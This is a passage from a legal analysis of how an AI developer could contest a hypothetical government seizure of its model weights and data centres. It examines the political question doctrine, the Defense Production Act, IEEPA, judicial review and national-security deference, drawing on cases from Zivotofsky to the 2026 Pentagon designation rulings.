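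Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed. Zivotofsky wanted to enforce a right that Congress had given him, so the Court had to decide what the law meant and whether it was constitutional. "This is what courts do," Roberts wrote. He called the doctrine a "narrow exception" to a court's duty to decide cases, and mentioned only the first two *Baker* factors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion left more room for the other factors, according to Lawfare's *Supreme Court Holds No Political Question in Zivotofsky*.

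Zivotofsky still lost when his case returned to the Supreme Court in 2015. The justices held that only the president has the power to recognise foreign governments, as Lawfare's *Summary of the Court's Opinion This Morning in Zivotofsky v. Kerry* explains, and that Congress could not use passports to override his position. A developer that gets past the political question doctrine would likewise still have to win on the merits.

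### A bombed factory and an occupied ranch

Two D.C. Circuit cases about property and the military show which claims that court treats as political questions. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in Africa, President Clinton ordered a missile strike on a factory in Sudan that he said was making an ingredient of nerve gas. The owners said it made more than half of Sudan's medicines and had no link to Osama bin Laden. They first sued for $50 million in compensation and lost. In a second lawsuit, they eventually dropped their demand for money and asked for a declaration that the United States had broken international law by not compensating them for a "mistaken and not justified" attack. They also wanted officials to retract statements linking them to bin Laden.

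All nine judges who heard the case in 2010 agreed that it had to be dismissed, but only five relied on the political question doctrine. Judge Thomas Griffith wrote for those five that a court can decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether its military action was wise. Whether the doctrine applies depends on "the question the plaintiff raises about the challenged action", not on the kind of action. Both of the owners' claims would have required a judge to decide whether Clinton had been right about the factory.

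Kavanaugh would have dismissed the case because the owners had not identified any law that allowed them to sue. He objected that the Supreme Court had never applied the political question doctrine to a claim that the executive had violated a statute. In his view, a court that refuses to enforce a statute against the president decides, without saying so, that Congress could not limit him. The Supreme Court supported his view two years later in *Zivotofsky*, when it reversed another D.C. Circuit opinion by Griffith. *El-Shifa* is still good law in the D.C. Circuit, which followed it in *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017) to dismiss a suit over a drone strike in Yemen.

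Temistocles Ramirez had more success in the D.C. Circuit in *Ramirez de Arellano v. Weinberger* (1984). Ramirez, a US citizen, owned a 14,000-acre cattle ranch in Honduras through a chain of companies. His complaint alleged that in 1983, without his permission, the US Army built a camp there to train soldiers from El Salvador. He said that crews bulldozed his pastures, stray bullets killed his cattle, and his workers were too frightened to tend the herd. He sued the Secretary of Defense and other officials, who replied that the camp was a Honduran project.

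The district judge dismissed the suit as an attack on the US military presence in Central America, but the D.C. Circuit reversed by six votes to four. Ramirez objected only to the camp's location on his land, not to the presence of American troops in Honduras. He claimed that no law or constitutional provision allowed officials to occupy his land, and that they had given him no notice or hearing. The majority considered these ordinary questions for a court and thought they raised no greater concern about the separation of powers than the wartime seizure of the steel mills had.

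Ramirez never got a ruling on whether the occupation was lawful. Later that month Congress passed a spending act that addressed the camp and his claim. The U.S. Justice Department's stay application, *Weinberger v. Ramirez de Arellano*, argued that the act left compensation to Honduras and diplomacy. In 1985 the Supreme Court vacated the D.C. Circuit's decision and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of the act. American troops had since left the ranch, and the appeals court ended the case. Its *Opinion on Remand from the Supreme Court in Ramirez v. Weinberger* (1986) said that buildings the Americans had left behind gave no grounds for an injunction, and that Ramirez would have to seek damages in a new lawsuit.

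*Ramirez* was vacated and does not bind later courts, so a developer could not safely rely on it alone. However, its central point was that courts can hear citizens' claims under the Takings and Due Process Clauses even when those claims affect foreign policy. The D.C. Circuit adopted that rule in a 1988 case about US policy in Nicaragua and repeated it in *Bancoult v. McNamara* (2006). The *El-Shifa* majority also quoted it.

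### Dismissal and deference

A court that finds a political question does not decide whether the government acted lawfully. The *El-Shifa* majority stressed that it was not endorsing the strike. The company would get no ruling on what the statute means, and usually no chance to demand documents or question officials. It might also get no compensation, because the doctrine can block those claims too, as it did in the factory owners' first lawsuit.

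Deference differs from the political question doctrine because a court that defers on some point, usually a factual one, still decides the case. Katsas did this when he ruled on Anthropic's statutory and constitutional claims. Anthropic lost, but it got a reasoned opinion that it could ask the court to reconsider. A later section covers how much deference courts give.

A court can reach the same result on an issue by calling it a political question or by finding that Congress left it to the executive. When the Secretary of State designates a foreign terrorist organisation, the D.C. Circuit will check whether the group is foreign, whether it engages in terrorism and whether officials followed the required procedure. It will not decide whether the group threatens national security. The *El-Shifa* majority called that issue a political question, while Kavanaugh thought Congress had left it to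 the secretary. On either view, the group can still win on the other three.

A developer should therefore expect little help from a judge in disputing whether the danger was real, but much more in disputing whether the law allowed the government's response. In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court focused on whether the law allowed the Chicago deployment.

### The same complaint, drafted twice

In the Friday-evening case, the company's executives may be angry and want to tell the court that the threat is imaginary. A complaint written in that mood might read:

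> 1. On Friday evening, officials ordered the company to surrender its model weights and control of its data centres, citing an imminent threat to national security.
> 2. There was no such threat. The officials relied on poor intelligence and misunderstood what the model can do.
> 3. The seizure was an overreaction that has made the country less safe.
> 4. The company asks the court to declare the seizure unjustified and to order officials to retract their claim that the company endangers the public.

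The government would probably get this version dismissed. Paragraphs 2 and 3 would require a judge to reconsider the intelligence and the wisdom of the response, and the retraction in paragraph 4 resembles one that the factory's owners requested. A judge might hesitate to extend *El-Shifa* from a missile strike abroad to a seizure at home. But the complaint would still have the defect Kavanaugh identified, because it names no law that the officials broke.

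The company could describe the same events this way:

> 1. On Friday evening, officials ordered the company to surrender its model weights and control of its data centres, citing an imminent threat to national security.
> 2. No act of Congress authorises the order, and the Constitution gives the president no power of his own to take private property in this way.
> 3. Insofar as officials rely on IEEPA, they have exceeded it. The act covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a 12% shareholder has no such interest in the company's weights or data centres.
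> 4. Officials gave the company no notice or opportunity to respond, which violated the Fifth Amendment.
> 5. For the purposes of these claims, the company does not dispute the officials' account of the threat.
> 6. The company asks the court to declare the order unlawful and to forbid officials to copy, use or keep the weights.

This version would probably survive. Paragraphs 2 and 4 follow Ramirez's two claims, and paragraph 3 raises a question about the meaning of IEEPA. The company might lose on paragraph 3, but a judge would have to interpret the statute to reject it. Paragraph 5 makes it hard for the government to argue that the judge would have to second-guess its intelligence.

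The concession in paragraph 5 covers only "these claims" because the company may have good evidence that officials invented the threat. It can use that evidence in a separate claim if a law makes the officials' reasons relevant. In Anthropic's California case, the risk of sabotage was relevant under section 3252 and the officials' motives were relevant under the First Amendment, so Lin could examine both without deciding whether the Pentagon's AI policy was wise.

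The judge will also hear about the threat when weighing the public interest in an injunction, and a suit that survives dismissal may still not win one. Before the full D.C. Circuit heard Ramirez's case, a three-judge panel agreed that it raised no political question but dismissed it anyway. Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, wrote that a court should not issue an injunction against military activity abroad, partly because Ramirez could seek compensation if the United States had taken his land.

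The company would need to adapt the second draft to the route the government takes. Paragraph 2 would be the main claim against an order without a statute, and a version of paragraph 3 would be the main claim against an order under the DPA or IEEPA. Against an ownership order under section 721, the company would emphasise notice, because the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that it could hear a due process claim even though the statute bars review of the president's findings. Against an act of Congress naming the company, it would argue that the act violates the Constitution, which *Zivotofsky* confirms is a question for the courts.

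### A takeover during a war

The political question argument would be more persuasive if the United States were at war and officials said they needed the model to fight. Choosing weapons and deciding how to use them are military decisions, and judges have no standard for deciding whether a commander needs a particular AI system. The government would add that a court cannot separate the decision to use the model from the seizure that made it possible.

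*Bancoult* is the best precedent for that last point. It concerned the people of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, whom the British and American governments allegedly removed in the 1960s and 1970s to make way for a US base on Diego Garcia. The islanders accepted that no court could review the decision to build the base, and challenged only how officials had removed them. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because it considered the policy inseparable from its implementation, calling the two "a sort of Möbius strip". The government could make the same argument about a war plan that depends on a developer's model weights.

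The developer would answer first with *Youngstown*, which the Supreme Court decided during the Korean War. The Court accepted that military commanders have broad powers in a theatre of war, but held that those powers did not extend to seizing private steel mills at home to keep them running.

*Bancoult* is also easy to distinguish. The islanders lived on British territory and, as the court noted, had made no constitutional claims. The ruling against compensation for the Sudanese factory has a similar limit. The Federal Circuit said in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States* (2004) that courts cannot supervise the president's decision to treat foreigners' property outside the United States as the enemy's. It added that the government cannot escape the Takings Clause merely by using soldiers to do what a civilian agency would have to pay for. US citizens' property gets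 the most protection in such cases and enemy aliens' property gets none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism*.

Courts have long decided disputes over property that the military took in wartime. After the Civil War, the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for three steamboats it had used to carry Union troops. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), oil companies sought compensation for depots in Manila that the Army had destroyed as Japanese forces arrived. The Court decided their claim instead of dismissing it as a political question, but it refused compensation, emphasising that the Army had destroyed the property rather than keeping it for its own use. If officials wiped a developer's servers moments before an enemy could steal the weights, the government could cite *Caltex* to avoid paying. Copying and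 running the weights would be more like using the steamboats.

This answer would be weaker if a foreign state were attacking the developer's data centres, a situation no court has considered. Officials could argue that the buildings were part of the theatre of war, which Truman could not plausibly say about steel mills in Ohio. The company should then challenge what officials did after the attack ended, such as keeping the weights, rather than their response during it.

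In the other situation, the military is already using the model in combat when the case reaches a judge. An order to switch it off would come close to directing a military operation. Ramirez avoided a similar problem by objecting only to the use of his land. The developer could likewise leave the current operation unchallenged and ask the judge to forbid further copying of the model, its transfer to a competitor, and its use outside that operation.

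## Testing the order against the emergency statutes

Once a judge agrees to hear the case, the company can argue that the statute cited by officials does not allow their actions, whether or not the emergency is real. The Ninth Circuit treated these as separate questions in *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982). A California company had exported laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without a licence. The export control law had lapsed, and President Gerald Ford was keeping its rules in force under an emergency statute. The judges declined to review the emergency itself, which they considered essentially political, but they checked whether Ford's rules fell within the powers Congress had given him. They found that the rules did, and the company lost.

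TikTok won on the same kind of question in September 2020. A judge in Washington accepted that China posed a significant security threat. He still blocked a ban on new downloads of the app, hours before it was due to take effect, because IEEPA does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials" with other countries.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 regulates how a president declares an emergency but barely limits when. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The act also requires the president to name the statutory powers he intends to use. If officials invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and no declaration mentioned it, the company's lawyers could prove the defect overnight, but the president could correct it just as quickly.

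IEEPA also requires that the threat come wholly or substantially from abroad and that the president use the act only to "deal with" that threat. In May 2025, the Court of International Trade held that tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China failed the second requirement because they put pressure on those governments without dealing with drug smuggling itself. The Supreme Court later decided the case on a different ground, so a developer could cite this reasoning but could not count on a court following it.

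### What officials can demand under the DPA

The DPA's compulsory powers do not require a declared emergency. Under Title I, the president can act when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which leaves a judge little to review. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would allow these powers only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had no Senate counterpart by August.

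Title I gives officials three related powers. They can require a company to perform defence contracts ahead of its other work, which for an AI developer would mean serving the government's requests first. They can make a company accept a contract it is capable of performing. They can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Governments have routinely used the first power, but Rozenshtein calls the other two largely untested. Allocation has mostly meant rationing metals such as copper and aluminium during the Korean War and redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

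Lawyers disagree about whether officials can use these powers to make a company supply something it does not already sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, notes that some agencies think they can. He disagrees, because he thinks Congress would have stated such a power clearly. Commerce Department rules partly support him, since they let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

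In February, the dispute between Anthropic and the government was over whether Claude without its contractual limits would be a new product. The government could argue that only the terms of sale would change, since the model and its weights would stay the same. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that nobody could buy Claude without them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the Defense Production Act and AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

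An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA defines "services" to include developing critical technology. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a New York magistrate judge refused to issue the order because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, whereas the DPA expressly allows compulsion.

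The Friday-evening order raises a different problem, because many developers sell access to a model and never hand over the weights. Such a developer could argue that the weights are not an item it supplies. That argument would be weaker if it had already placed copies on a cloud company's servers, and very weak if it had licensed the weights to other customers.

The company's better argument is that allocation does not include taking possession. The Commerce rules define allocation as control over the distribution of materials, services or facilities, which fits rationing much better than seizure. The original DPA also dealt with requisition in a separate title, now repealed. If the allocation power already covered seizure, Congress would not have needed that title. No court has ruled on this argument in an AI case, but it seems strong.

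Officials would have a much better case for reserving computing time. They could leave the developer in charge of its data centres but order it to set aside, say, 80% of their capacity for military work. Such an order would resemble historical uses of allocation but could still leave the developer with little control over its business.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which also remains in force, does allow seizure. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If the supplier refuses, the government can take over its plants and run them, paying fair compensation. Truman's lawyers admitted in 1952 that they had not met the statute's conditions. The Friday-evening takeover order would fail for the same reason, because officials did not first place an order for goods that the company refused. A better-prepared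 administration might try section 18, though it would have to persuade a judge that model weights are "articles or materials".

### Judicial review and the December deadline

Government lawyers may argue that section 709 of the DPA bars courts from reviewing these orders. The 1950 version excluded functions under the act from almost all of the APA. The current version exempts only DPA regulations, and only from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, which govern how agencies make rules and hold hearings. It does not mention sections 701 to 706, which let courts review what agencies do. A developer may therefore have trouble arguing that Commerce had to follow the APA's procedures, but it can still argue that an official exceeded the authority the statute grants.

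The DPA may also have expired by the time officials act. The most recent extension moved its expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the extension in early September as part of a temporary spending law, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress had not passed a replacement for that law by November 30, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. A new spending law would keep the DPA in force only if it also extended the act.

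Title I of the DPA would not support an order issued a week after December 11, 2026, unless Congress extended it beyond that date. Some parts of the DPA are permanent, including section 721 on foreign investment. Contracts that officials had already imposed would also survive, so a developer that had accepted one under protest could not escape it by waiting for the act to expire. During a lapse in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies could not issue new priority contracts but that existing ones continued.

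### IEEPA and the 12% shareholder

Blocking property under IEEPA means freezing it. The owner keeps title but cannot sell, move or use the property without a licence from the Treasury. The power applies to property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest", so its reach in the Friday-evening case depends on what the foreign investor has an interest in.

The investor clearly owns its shares, but the company owns the weights and the data centres. The Supreme Court said in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that owning a corporation's shares does not by itself give the shareholder title to the corporation's assets. Treasury practice also helps the company, because when the government blocks a foreign investor, Treasury automatically extends the block to a company only if blocked persons own at least 50% of it.

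The government would cite *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), in which an Illinois charity argued that officials could not freeze its assets, because their owner was an American corporation. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected that argument and considered who might control and benefit from the assets rather than who held legal title. Under that approach, the investor's contract matters more than the size of its stake. A passive 12% holder has little control over the weights, but an investor with a right to use the model, or a veto over its release, would give the government a plausible argument.

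The government cannot automatically keep even property with a foreign interest. A 2001 amendment to IEEPA lets the president confiscate property when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. The property must belong to a foreign person, organisation or country that he determines took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in 2003 to take about $1.7 billion in frozen Iraqi state assets. An American developer is not a foreign person, so the president could not use this power to confiscate its weights, even in wartime.

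#### *Dames & Moore v. Regan*

The government has one good precedent for using IEEPA to move property as well as freeze it. After Iran took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, sued Iran for about $3.4 million in unpaid bills and obtained court orders against the property of Iranian banks. In January 1981, Carter agreed to return the assets and move American claims to an international tribunal in exchange for the hostages. Dames & Moore sued the Treasury secretary to stop this.

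The Supreme Court ruled for the government in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), eight days after hearing argument. It held that IEEPA allowed the president to cancel court orders attaching Iranian assets and to transfer those assets, because the act lets him "nullify" rights and "compel" transfers. The Court found nothing in IEEPA that let him suspend Americans' claims against Iran, but it upheld the suspension because presidents had long settled citizens' claims against foreign governments and Congress had accepted the practice.

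Officials seizing an AI developer would quote the passage in Dames & Moore v. Regan about compelling transfers. The company could answer that the assets in that case belonged to Iran and went back to Iran, whereas officials now want to keep an American company's property. It could add that Congress would not have needed a separate confiscation clause in 2001 if "compel" already covered confiscation. The passage about congressional acceptance would help officials even less, because Congress has never accepted a practice of seizing AI developers.

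| What IEEPA requires or allows | The investor's 12% of the shares | The weights and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| A declared emergency over a threat substantially from abroad | Easy to meet if officials cite foreign hackers, harder if they fear a domestic accident | The same |
| A foreign interest | Clearly present | Doubtful, unless the investor has contractual rights over them |
| Freezing | Officials could stop the investor selling or voting its shares | Only if a judge finds a foreign interest |
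| Compelled transfer | Arguable under *Dames & Moore* | Weak, even if a judge finds a foreign interest |
| Confiscation | Only if the investor took part in hostilities or an attack | Unavailable |

Officials could therefore probably use IEEPA to neutralise the foreign investor. They would need a much more adventurous reading to take the company's models.

### What *Learning Resources* adds

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs. President Trump had relied on that power to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. No earlier president had used the act, which Congress passed in 1977, to impose tariffs.

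Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "regulate" covers much of what governments do but does not usually include taxing. The government could not identify another statute in which the word included taxing. In IEEPA, it appears beside eight other verbs, such as "investigate", "nullify" and "prohibit", none of which concerns raising revenue. The government argued that a president who can ban imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The Court answered that tariffs were "different in kind, not degree", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The Court also distinguished *Dames & Moore* as "exceedingly narrow".

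Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for actions of extraordinary economic and political significance. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it is not binding. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough without the doctrine.

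In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that a tariff is an ordinary way to regulate imports. Two years before Congress passed IEEPA, he noted, an appeals court had upheld a tariff under similar words in an earlier statute. He thought this made the authority to impose tariffs clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine, if the doctrine applied. Kavanaugh had also written in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

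The decision helps a developer but does not settle its case. Tariffs are taxes, and the majority relied heavily on the difference between taxing and regulating. A seizure is closer to what IEEPA covers. The government would quote the dictionary definition that Roberts used, which includes "control", and his description of the act's other verbs as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce".

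The company should therefore copy the decision's method instead of comparing seizures to tariffs. When Congress has authorised the taking of private property, it has usually done so expressly and with conditions, as in the 1948 act and IEEPA's confiscation clause. The company's lawyers can present this argument as an ordinary reading of the text, which might attract Kagan's group, and add the major questions doctrine for Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett. They might also win over Kavanaugh, who dissented, because he relied on an earlier ruling that had upheld tariffs, and no similar ruling supports seizing a developer under IEEPA.

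Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the government kept collecting the money until the importers won at the Supreme Court. The justices vacated the judgment for Learning Resources, the toy company that gave the case its name, because it should have sued in the Court of International Trade. They affirmed the ruling for importers who had filed there.

### When the president signs the order

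A developer with a strong argument under the statute still needs a legal basis for suing. The APA provides one only if an agency made the decision. *Franklin v. Massachusetts* held that the president is not an agency under the act. Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress because of the way the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. The department only reported the figures to the president, who then sent Congress the final allocation of seats. Because the president took the last step, the Court found no final agency action to review under the APA, though it did consider the state's constitutional claims.

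For the developer, it therefore matters who makes the final decision. The DPA gives its powers to the president, but under a 2012 executive order the Secretary of Commerce exercises them over most industrial goods and services. The company could challenge an order from the secretary under the APA. If the president made the decision himself and the secretary only carried it out, the government would argue that *Franklin* applies. Judges have disagreed about whether an agency's use of powers delegated by the president counts as agency action. A judge in Washington, D.C., treated the State Department's permit for a bridge to Canada as presidential action, while a judge in Montana reviewed its permit for the Keystone XL pipeline as agency action.

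The company might try to avoid the APA by arguing that a president who exceeds a statute violates the separation of powers. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) largely prevents this. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, claiming that officials had not followed the base-closing statute. The Supreme Court treated the claim as statutory, not constitutional, and held that courts cannot review a choice Congress left to the president's discretion. In August 2025, the D.C. Circuit relied on *Dalton* to reject a constitutional claim by groups whose foreign aid funding the administration had cut off. Henderson wrote that opinion and Katsas joined it, and both later sat on Anthropic's case.

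*Dalton* gives the government an odd incentive to cite a statute such as the DPA or IEEPA, even unconvincingly. The Court distinguished *Youngstown* because Truman's lawyers had conceded that no statute authorised the seizure. A president who cites no statute therefore faces a straightforward constitutional claim, while one who does can argue that the dispute is only about what the statute means.

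The company would then have to bring an ultra vires claim, the kind Anthropic lost in California. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said such claims rarely succeed, and Justice Kavanaugh compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The challenger must show that an agency acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. The claim is also unavailable if another procedure gives the challenger a meaningful chance of review. In that case, the Court refused to let Texas and a landowner use an ultra vires claim to challenge a licence to store nuclear waste in the west of the state. They could not use the normal review procedure because they had not properly joined the commission's proceedings.

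A seized developer could meet the last condition more easily than Texas did, since it might have no other way to challenge an order signed by the president. It would have more trouble finding a specific prohibition. The DPA forbids officials to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the president finds that it is scarce and critical. That would help if officials cut off the company's commercial customers without that finding, but not if they only copied the weights. IEEPA bars the president from using its powers for any purpose except dealing with the declared threat. A judge might accept this as a specific prohibition if officials had plainly used a foreign emergency to settle a domestic dispute.

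These obstacles are serious but not absolute. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit blocked the Labor Department from enforcing President Clinton's order against federal contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because the order conflicted with labour law. The court read *Dalton* as covering only decisions that Congress had left to the president without limits. The developer's lawyers should argue for the same reading and plead a separate *Youngstown* claim in case no statute applies.

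## Deference to the government's account of the threat

A developer can win on the meaning of a statute without disputing the danger, but officials will still base their defence on that danger. They will file sworn statements about what the model can do, who might misuse it and why nothing short of a takeover would be safe. The judge must then decide how far to rely on those statements. A judge who defers accepts the government's view if it is reasonable, even if the judge might have reached a different one.

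Judges have practical reasons to defer to the government's account of a threat. Suppose an intelligence official swears that a foreign group plans to use the developer's model against hospitals. The evidence may come from an informant the official cannot name, and the prediction may depend on years spent watching the group. People may die if the judge wrongly disbelieves the official, whereas a company loses its property if the judge wrongly believes the official. The Constitution also makes the president commander in chief, and voters can remove a president who misjudges a threat but cannot remove a federal judge.

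Courts have less reason to defer to officials' expertise on AI than on a foreign army, because the developer usually knows its model better than officials do. But nobody fully understands why a large model behaves as it does, and that uncertainty can help the government. When the D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's case in May, the judges asked whether the "black box" nature of the company's systems justified the risk designation, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

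### What the Supreme Court has deferred to

Government lawyers often cite the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because he had a criminal record, which he had not fully disclosed, and past drinking problems. He lost his job and appealed to the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, but not whether it had been right to refuse the clearance. Granting a clearance means predicting what someone might do under pressure, and the Court thought outsiders could not sensibly review such a prediction or decide how much risk of error was acceptable.

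*Egan* is less useful to officials seizing a company than its broad language suggests. The case concerned access to the government's own secrets, and nobody has a right to a clearance, whereas a developer owns its weights. The Court also said that judges are reluctant to intrude on military affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and Congress has provided for review of some security decisions, including FASCSA exclusions. Fisher (2009) pointed out in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that the case was originally about what Congress intended, although officials often cite it to claim broad presidential powers.

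The government is in a very strong position on security clearances. The D.C. Circuit had never agreed to review the merits of an individual clearance decision, according to *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal. A district judge recently ordered officials to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after finding that they had retaliated against him. Even so, an administration could pressure a developer by withdrawing its engineers' clearances, with much less legal risk than if it took the weights.

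In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court deferred to the government on how harm might come about. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support", including training, to groups the United States lists as terrorist organisations. A human rights group wanted to teach one of them, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The human rights group argued that lessons in peaceful methods could not help terrorism, and that punishing such teaching would violate the First Amendment.

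The Court ruled 6–3 for the government. It accepted the view of Congress and a State Department official that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. It did not require specific proof, because the government was trying to prevent harm that had not yet happened. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court would not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that the government had not shown how these particular lessons would help terrorists.

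Officials could use similar reasoning to argue that an attacker might exploit a model that a developer shares for good purposes. The developer could reply that in *Humanitarian Law Project* Congress had made the same finding as the executive. A judge reviewing a presidential order issued without a statute would have only the executive's account of the threat.

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld, five to four, a proclamation restricting entry by people from several countries, most with Muslim majorities. The statute let the president suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he found that their entry would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States". The Court held that he had made that finding and did not have to defend it in detail. The challengers also argued that the true motive was religious, citing Trump's campaign call to bar Muslims from the country. The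 Court considered his statements but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to its stated security purpose. It found that the policy was, partly because agencies had spent months reviewing how other countries share information about travellers.

A developer would argue that this lenient test applies only to immigration, where presidents have unusually wide powers over foreigners outside the country. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* acknowledges that the reasoning extends beyond immigration, because the Court relied on the executive's general advantage in predicting threats. No Supreme Court decision has applied the test to an order taking an American company's property.

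### When the stated reason is not the real one

A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's explanation for wanting to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the record showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it before the Justice Department agreed to.

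Roberts wrote that the evidence before Ross could have supported adding the question. Ross lost because the reason he gave "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the matter back for a genuine explanation, and the administration soon dropped the question because it had to start printing the forms. An official can therefore lose in court over a reasonable decision if he gives a false reason for it.

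Neither *Hawaii* nor the census case settles what a judge should do when an agency gives a national security reason that its own records contradict. *Hawaii* concerned a president's order, and the census case concerned an agency decision under the APA that had nothing to do with security. In Anthropic's litigation, Judge Lin applied the census case, while the D.C. Circuit majority emphasised deference. The census case rests on the APA, so it would help a developer mainly against an order from an agency head. Against an order from the president, the developer would need a constitutional claim that makes motive relevant, such as retaliation for speech.

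### When the Pentagon's evidence failed

Judges can also reject a security finding without doubting the government's sincerity. In January 2021, the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the designation in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021) on March 12, three days before the restrictions were due to begin. He did so even though he said he owed the Pentagon heightened deference because the case involved national security.

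The Pentagon had explained its decision in a two-page memo that misquoted the statute and relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. One was that the company planned to invest in AI and fifth-generation mobile networks, which also have military uses. Contreras replied that these technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that by the Pentagon's reasoning even American companies with Chinese subsidiaries might qualify. The other was that a Chinese ministry had given Xiaomi's chief executive an award for building "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the makers of infant formula and a well-known chili sauce.

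The memo did not explain how either fact showed a military connection. Contreras also rejected the Pentagon's reading of the statute, which covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry. Government lawyers argued that the phrase included companies that shared a "common purpose" with either one. Contreras held that it required effective control or common ownership, partly because the Pentagon's own regulations defined an affiliate in much the same way.

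On May 5, Contreras granted a second injunction, in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Dept. of Defense* (2021), this time to a Chinese software company, again finding that the Pentagon's designation was probably unlawful. Neither case reached a final ruling on the merits. The government dropped Xiaomi's designation that month, and Luokung ended its suit in June after a new executive order let Americans buy its shares, as Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021) reported.

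One judge decided both cases, but in August 2026 another judge of the same court, James Boasberg, did much the same in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). WuXi AppTec does research and manufacturing for drug companies. The Pentagon said that a fund linked to a Chinese state-owned aviation company held 5.32% of WuXi, but the Pentagon's sources showed that the fund had put 5.32% of its own money into WuXi shares. By WuXi's calculation, the fund had owned about 0.001% of the company.

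The Pentagon also claimed that WuXi had conducted studies with universities under the supervision of a Chinese defence agency. The document it cited listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory and gave the University of Michigan a more prominent role, so the Pentagon's logic would have made that university a Chinese military company too. Boasberg called his review "extremely deferential" and left it to the Pentagon to judge how dangerous a company's ties to the Chinese state might be, but he blocked the designation because the Pentagon had misdescribed its evidence.

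A week later, the D.C. Circuit showed how much officials can still infer from thin evidence. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the Pentagon said that the drone maker DJI was receiving Chinese government help. It relied on a news article that described the benefits of a status DJI held, and the judges thought it reasonable to infer that DJI was actually getting those benefits. But they would not uphold a second finding, that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, on the public record alone. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation for that finding, and government lawyers tried to supply a new one in court. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), judges can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. The D.C. Circuit sent that issue back to the district judge, who could read the classified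 version.

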